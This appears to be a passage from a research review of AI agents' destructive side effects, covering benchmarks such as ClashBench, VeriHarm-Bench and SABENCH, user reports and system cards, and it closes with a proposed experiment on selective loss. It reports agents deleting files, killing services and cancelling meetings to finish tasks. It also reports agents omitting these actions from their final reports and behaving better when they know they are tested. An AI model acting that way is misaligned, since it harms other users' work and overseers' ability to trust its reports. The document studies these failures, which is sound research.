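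Much of the damage in *Task Success Is Not Enough* seems to come from misunderstanding. Its benchmark, SABENCH, tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs and were about twice as common when the records were linked, as in a series of meetings or a customer's email with a related ticket. The paper calls this difference an association, so it doesn't establish that agents selectively damage valuable records, although linked records may be more valuable than isolated ones because other work depends on them.

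The published rates and task counts suggest a different explanation. Some requests were deliberately ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails fit the description. The agent's instructions told it to ask which one the user meant. The last column below is calculated from the other two and the number of tasks of each kind.

| Records involved | All requests | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
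|---|---|---|---|
| Linked within one tool | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Linked across tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Within reach of outsiders | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Isolated | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |

Agents damaged linked records more often than isolated ones only when the request was ambiguous, so links probably make it harder for an agent to notice that it should ask. This finding is based on only 21 ambiguous tasks with linked records, many of them variations on the same template. In a follow-up with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent but also lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

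Agents can also misjudge whether something needs fixing. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents for faults in correct work. In one of their 365 tasks, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error and asks the agent to sort it out. One agent found that no replacement was available and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. This did not fix the error, so the damage came from deferring to a false accusation rather than from making progress on the task. The worst of the 14 models tested damaged correct work in 60 percent of runs.

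In some cases, an agent both gains from the damage and misjudges the situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Breaking in served their assigned task, but they had false information about whose systems they were attacking.

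### Damage that helps the agent finish

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents destroy things because doing so helps their task. The researchers built 268 cases in which an agent's task needs something that another task is already using, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. For each case, they checked that the agent's task succeeds when the resource is free, fails or slows down while the other task is using it, and succeeds again once the other task releases it. The agent therefore has something to gain by taking the resource from the other task.

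Across 17 models, agents finished their own task while the other task failed in 44.5 percent of runs. GPT-5.5 shut down a running AI service to free a graphics processor for a training job. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's regular meeting to book its room for a client. Agents deliberately interfered in 68.5 percent of the runs in which they had explicitly recognised the conflict, and in 36.1 percent of the other runs.

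Agents completed a takeover in 54.5 percent of runs when the other task held an exclusive lock, but in only 13.9 percent when the two tasks could share a resource such as processor time at reduced speed. Part of the gap may arise because a task that has to share often slows down without failing. But agents were also less likely to try to interfere when sharing was possible, which fits the idea that they do more damage when they can't otherwise proceed. Telling agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the overall takeover rate by about 6 points, to 38.2 percent.

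This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, in which an agent takes resources from something its objective omits. But Xie and colleagues varied how much of a resource the other task held without assigning the task a value, so their results can't show selective loss. If an agent needs 30 GB of memory, and one job is using 40 GB while three others use 10 GB each, stopping the large job frees enough memory in one step. Agents that stop the largest job first will destroy the most valuable work first if large jobs tend to be the important ones, but will do little harm if large jobs tend to be forgotten experiments.

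Crews in *HarvestBench* could also take corn from a neighbour's field, and the average crew took between 1.9 and 4.3 of the neighbour's five crops per shift. The morality briefing sharply reduced the number of animals that most models killed but did not significantly affect the theft. GPT-5.6 Terra, which spared nearly every animal, still took three of the five crops. One possible reason is that stolen corn added to the harvest while dead animals added nothing. Brazilek and colleagues favour another explanation, that the game paused for the model to decide what to do about each animal but never paused at the neighbour's fence. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the corn differed from the animals in both respects.

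Shortcuts in programming can be destructive too. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 150 harmless requests. One request was for a script that adds the contents of one file to another without duplicating them if it is run again. An agent prevented duplication by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95.1 percent of the tasks. They completed 58.2 percent while causing the harm the benchmark specified, and only 37.0 percent without causing it.

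Chen and colleagues reworded ordinary tasks up to five times each until a weaker agent finished the task and caused harm. They chose their 150 cases from the ones where this worked, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. The results do show that stronger agents often cause the same harm as weaker ones. Each case is scored only on whether a single harm happens, so losing a scratch file counts as much as losing the only copy of someone's work.

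### What users report

User reports describe real losses and their severity. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 reports on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these, or 60 percent, as high or critical in severity. Data loss featured in 170. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session.

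People rarely report losing something they don't want, so we can't conclude from public reports that agents mostly destroy valuable things. Suppose agents delete 1,000 worthless files and 10 valuable ones, and users report half of the valuable losses but only one in 500 of the worthless ones. There would be five reports about valuable files and two about worthless ones, even though 99 percent of the deleted files were worthless. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that public reports lean towards severe failures and say they can't estimate failure rates from these reports.

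Users also can't report what they don't notice. In 31.9 percent of the checked cases where agents in *ClashBench* had deliberately and successfully taken a resource from another task, their final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what they had done about it. Unnoticed losses could be more or less valuable than the ones people find.

The reports are more useful as evidence of how damage happens. In 141 cases, Al Hasan and Biswas judged that the agent had treated something critical, such as a login system or a password file, like any other file. An agent that ignores value this way would cause selective loss only if valuable things happened to be more useful to its task or easier to damage.

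Credentials such as passwords give access to other systems, which makes them both valuable to their owner and useful to an optimizer. In one report, a user asked an agent to find out why a service was refusing access. The agent searched the user's computer, found a file of secret credentials and used them in a command that exposed them in an outside company's logs. A single case can't show how common this is.

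### Newer models

Most of these tests used models that already have successors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two new versions on 9 November. The main public evidence on side effects in the newest models comes from system cards, the reports companies publish about a model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. Measurements of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This suggests that the model did damage for the sake of the task more than through misunderstanding, but it doesn't show whether the model was more likely to destroy valuable things than worthless ones. The summary of agent tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September,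 deals mainly with malicious requests and attacks by outsiders.

A model can improve on its developer's own tests and still cause plenty of damage. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also had the lowest takeover rate in *ClashBench*, but it was still 25.2 percent.

Newer models are also better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from its behaviour audit, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. In *HarvestBench*, telling Claude Sonnet 5 that it was being evaluated cut the share of animals it drove over from 19.0 to 10.1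 percent. Agents may therefore do more damage in ordinary use than in tests.

### An experiment on selective loss

To test directly for selective loss, researchers would have to vary a thing's value independently of how useful its removal is to the agent. They could do this with a full disk. Suppose they create 100 large files and 100 small ones, and give half of each group a value of 10 and the other half a value of 1. All the files would be recordings and notes, but the more valuable ones would be the only copies, while the others would have good backups. A log on the disk would list the backups, so that an agent could find out which files mattered. The user would then ask the agent to free up some space, without saying how much or mentioning value.

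The researchers would repeat the task with three arrangements of the files, in which 80, 50 or 20 of the 100 valuable files are large. When 50 are large, size and value are unrelated. The table compares two imaginary agents. The indifferent agent deletes 40 percent of large files and 10 percent of small ones, whatever their value. The careful agent deletes ordinary files at the same rates, but only 20 percent of large valuable files and no small valuable ones.

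| Valuable files that are large | Indifferent agent deletes (valuable, ordinary) | Covariance | Careful agent deletes (valuable, ordinary) | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 34, 16 | 0.41 | 16, 16 | 0 |
| 50 of 100 | 25, 25 | 0 | 10, 25 | −0.34 |
| 20 of 100 | 16, 34 | −0.41 | 4, 34 | −0.68 |

Results from a single arrangement could mislead. When most valuable files are large, the careful agent's avoidance of valuable files offsets its tendency to choose large ones, so its covariance is zero and it looks indifferent to value. The indifferent agent's covariance is zero when size and value are unrelated. Comparing all three arrangements separates an agent's response to size from its response to value. If an agent's covariance were positive even when size and value were unrelated, something other than size would be leading it to the valuable files.

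The experiment also has to distinguish files the agent deletes to free up space from files it deletes through misunderstanding. Researchers could give the agent the same files on a disk with plenty of free space and ask it to do some other job in the folder. It wouldn't need to make room, so any deletions would show how often it deletes files for other reasons. The user could also put certain files explicitly off limits. If the agent deleted those files only when the disk was full, it would be deleting them because it needed the space.

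Files on the same disk aren't independent observations, so the researchers should treat each run as one result, as Brazilek and colleagues did with each shift. They should also calculate the covariance both per file and per gigabyte, since the two can give different results.

The results would show how an agent responds to file size and value, but predicting its effect on real disks would also require knowing how closely size and value are correlated there. Researchers could ask a sample of owners what they would pay to keep each file and compare the answers with file sizes, much as biologists have compared the weight of fish with the number of eggs they lay.
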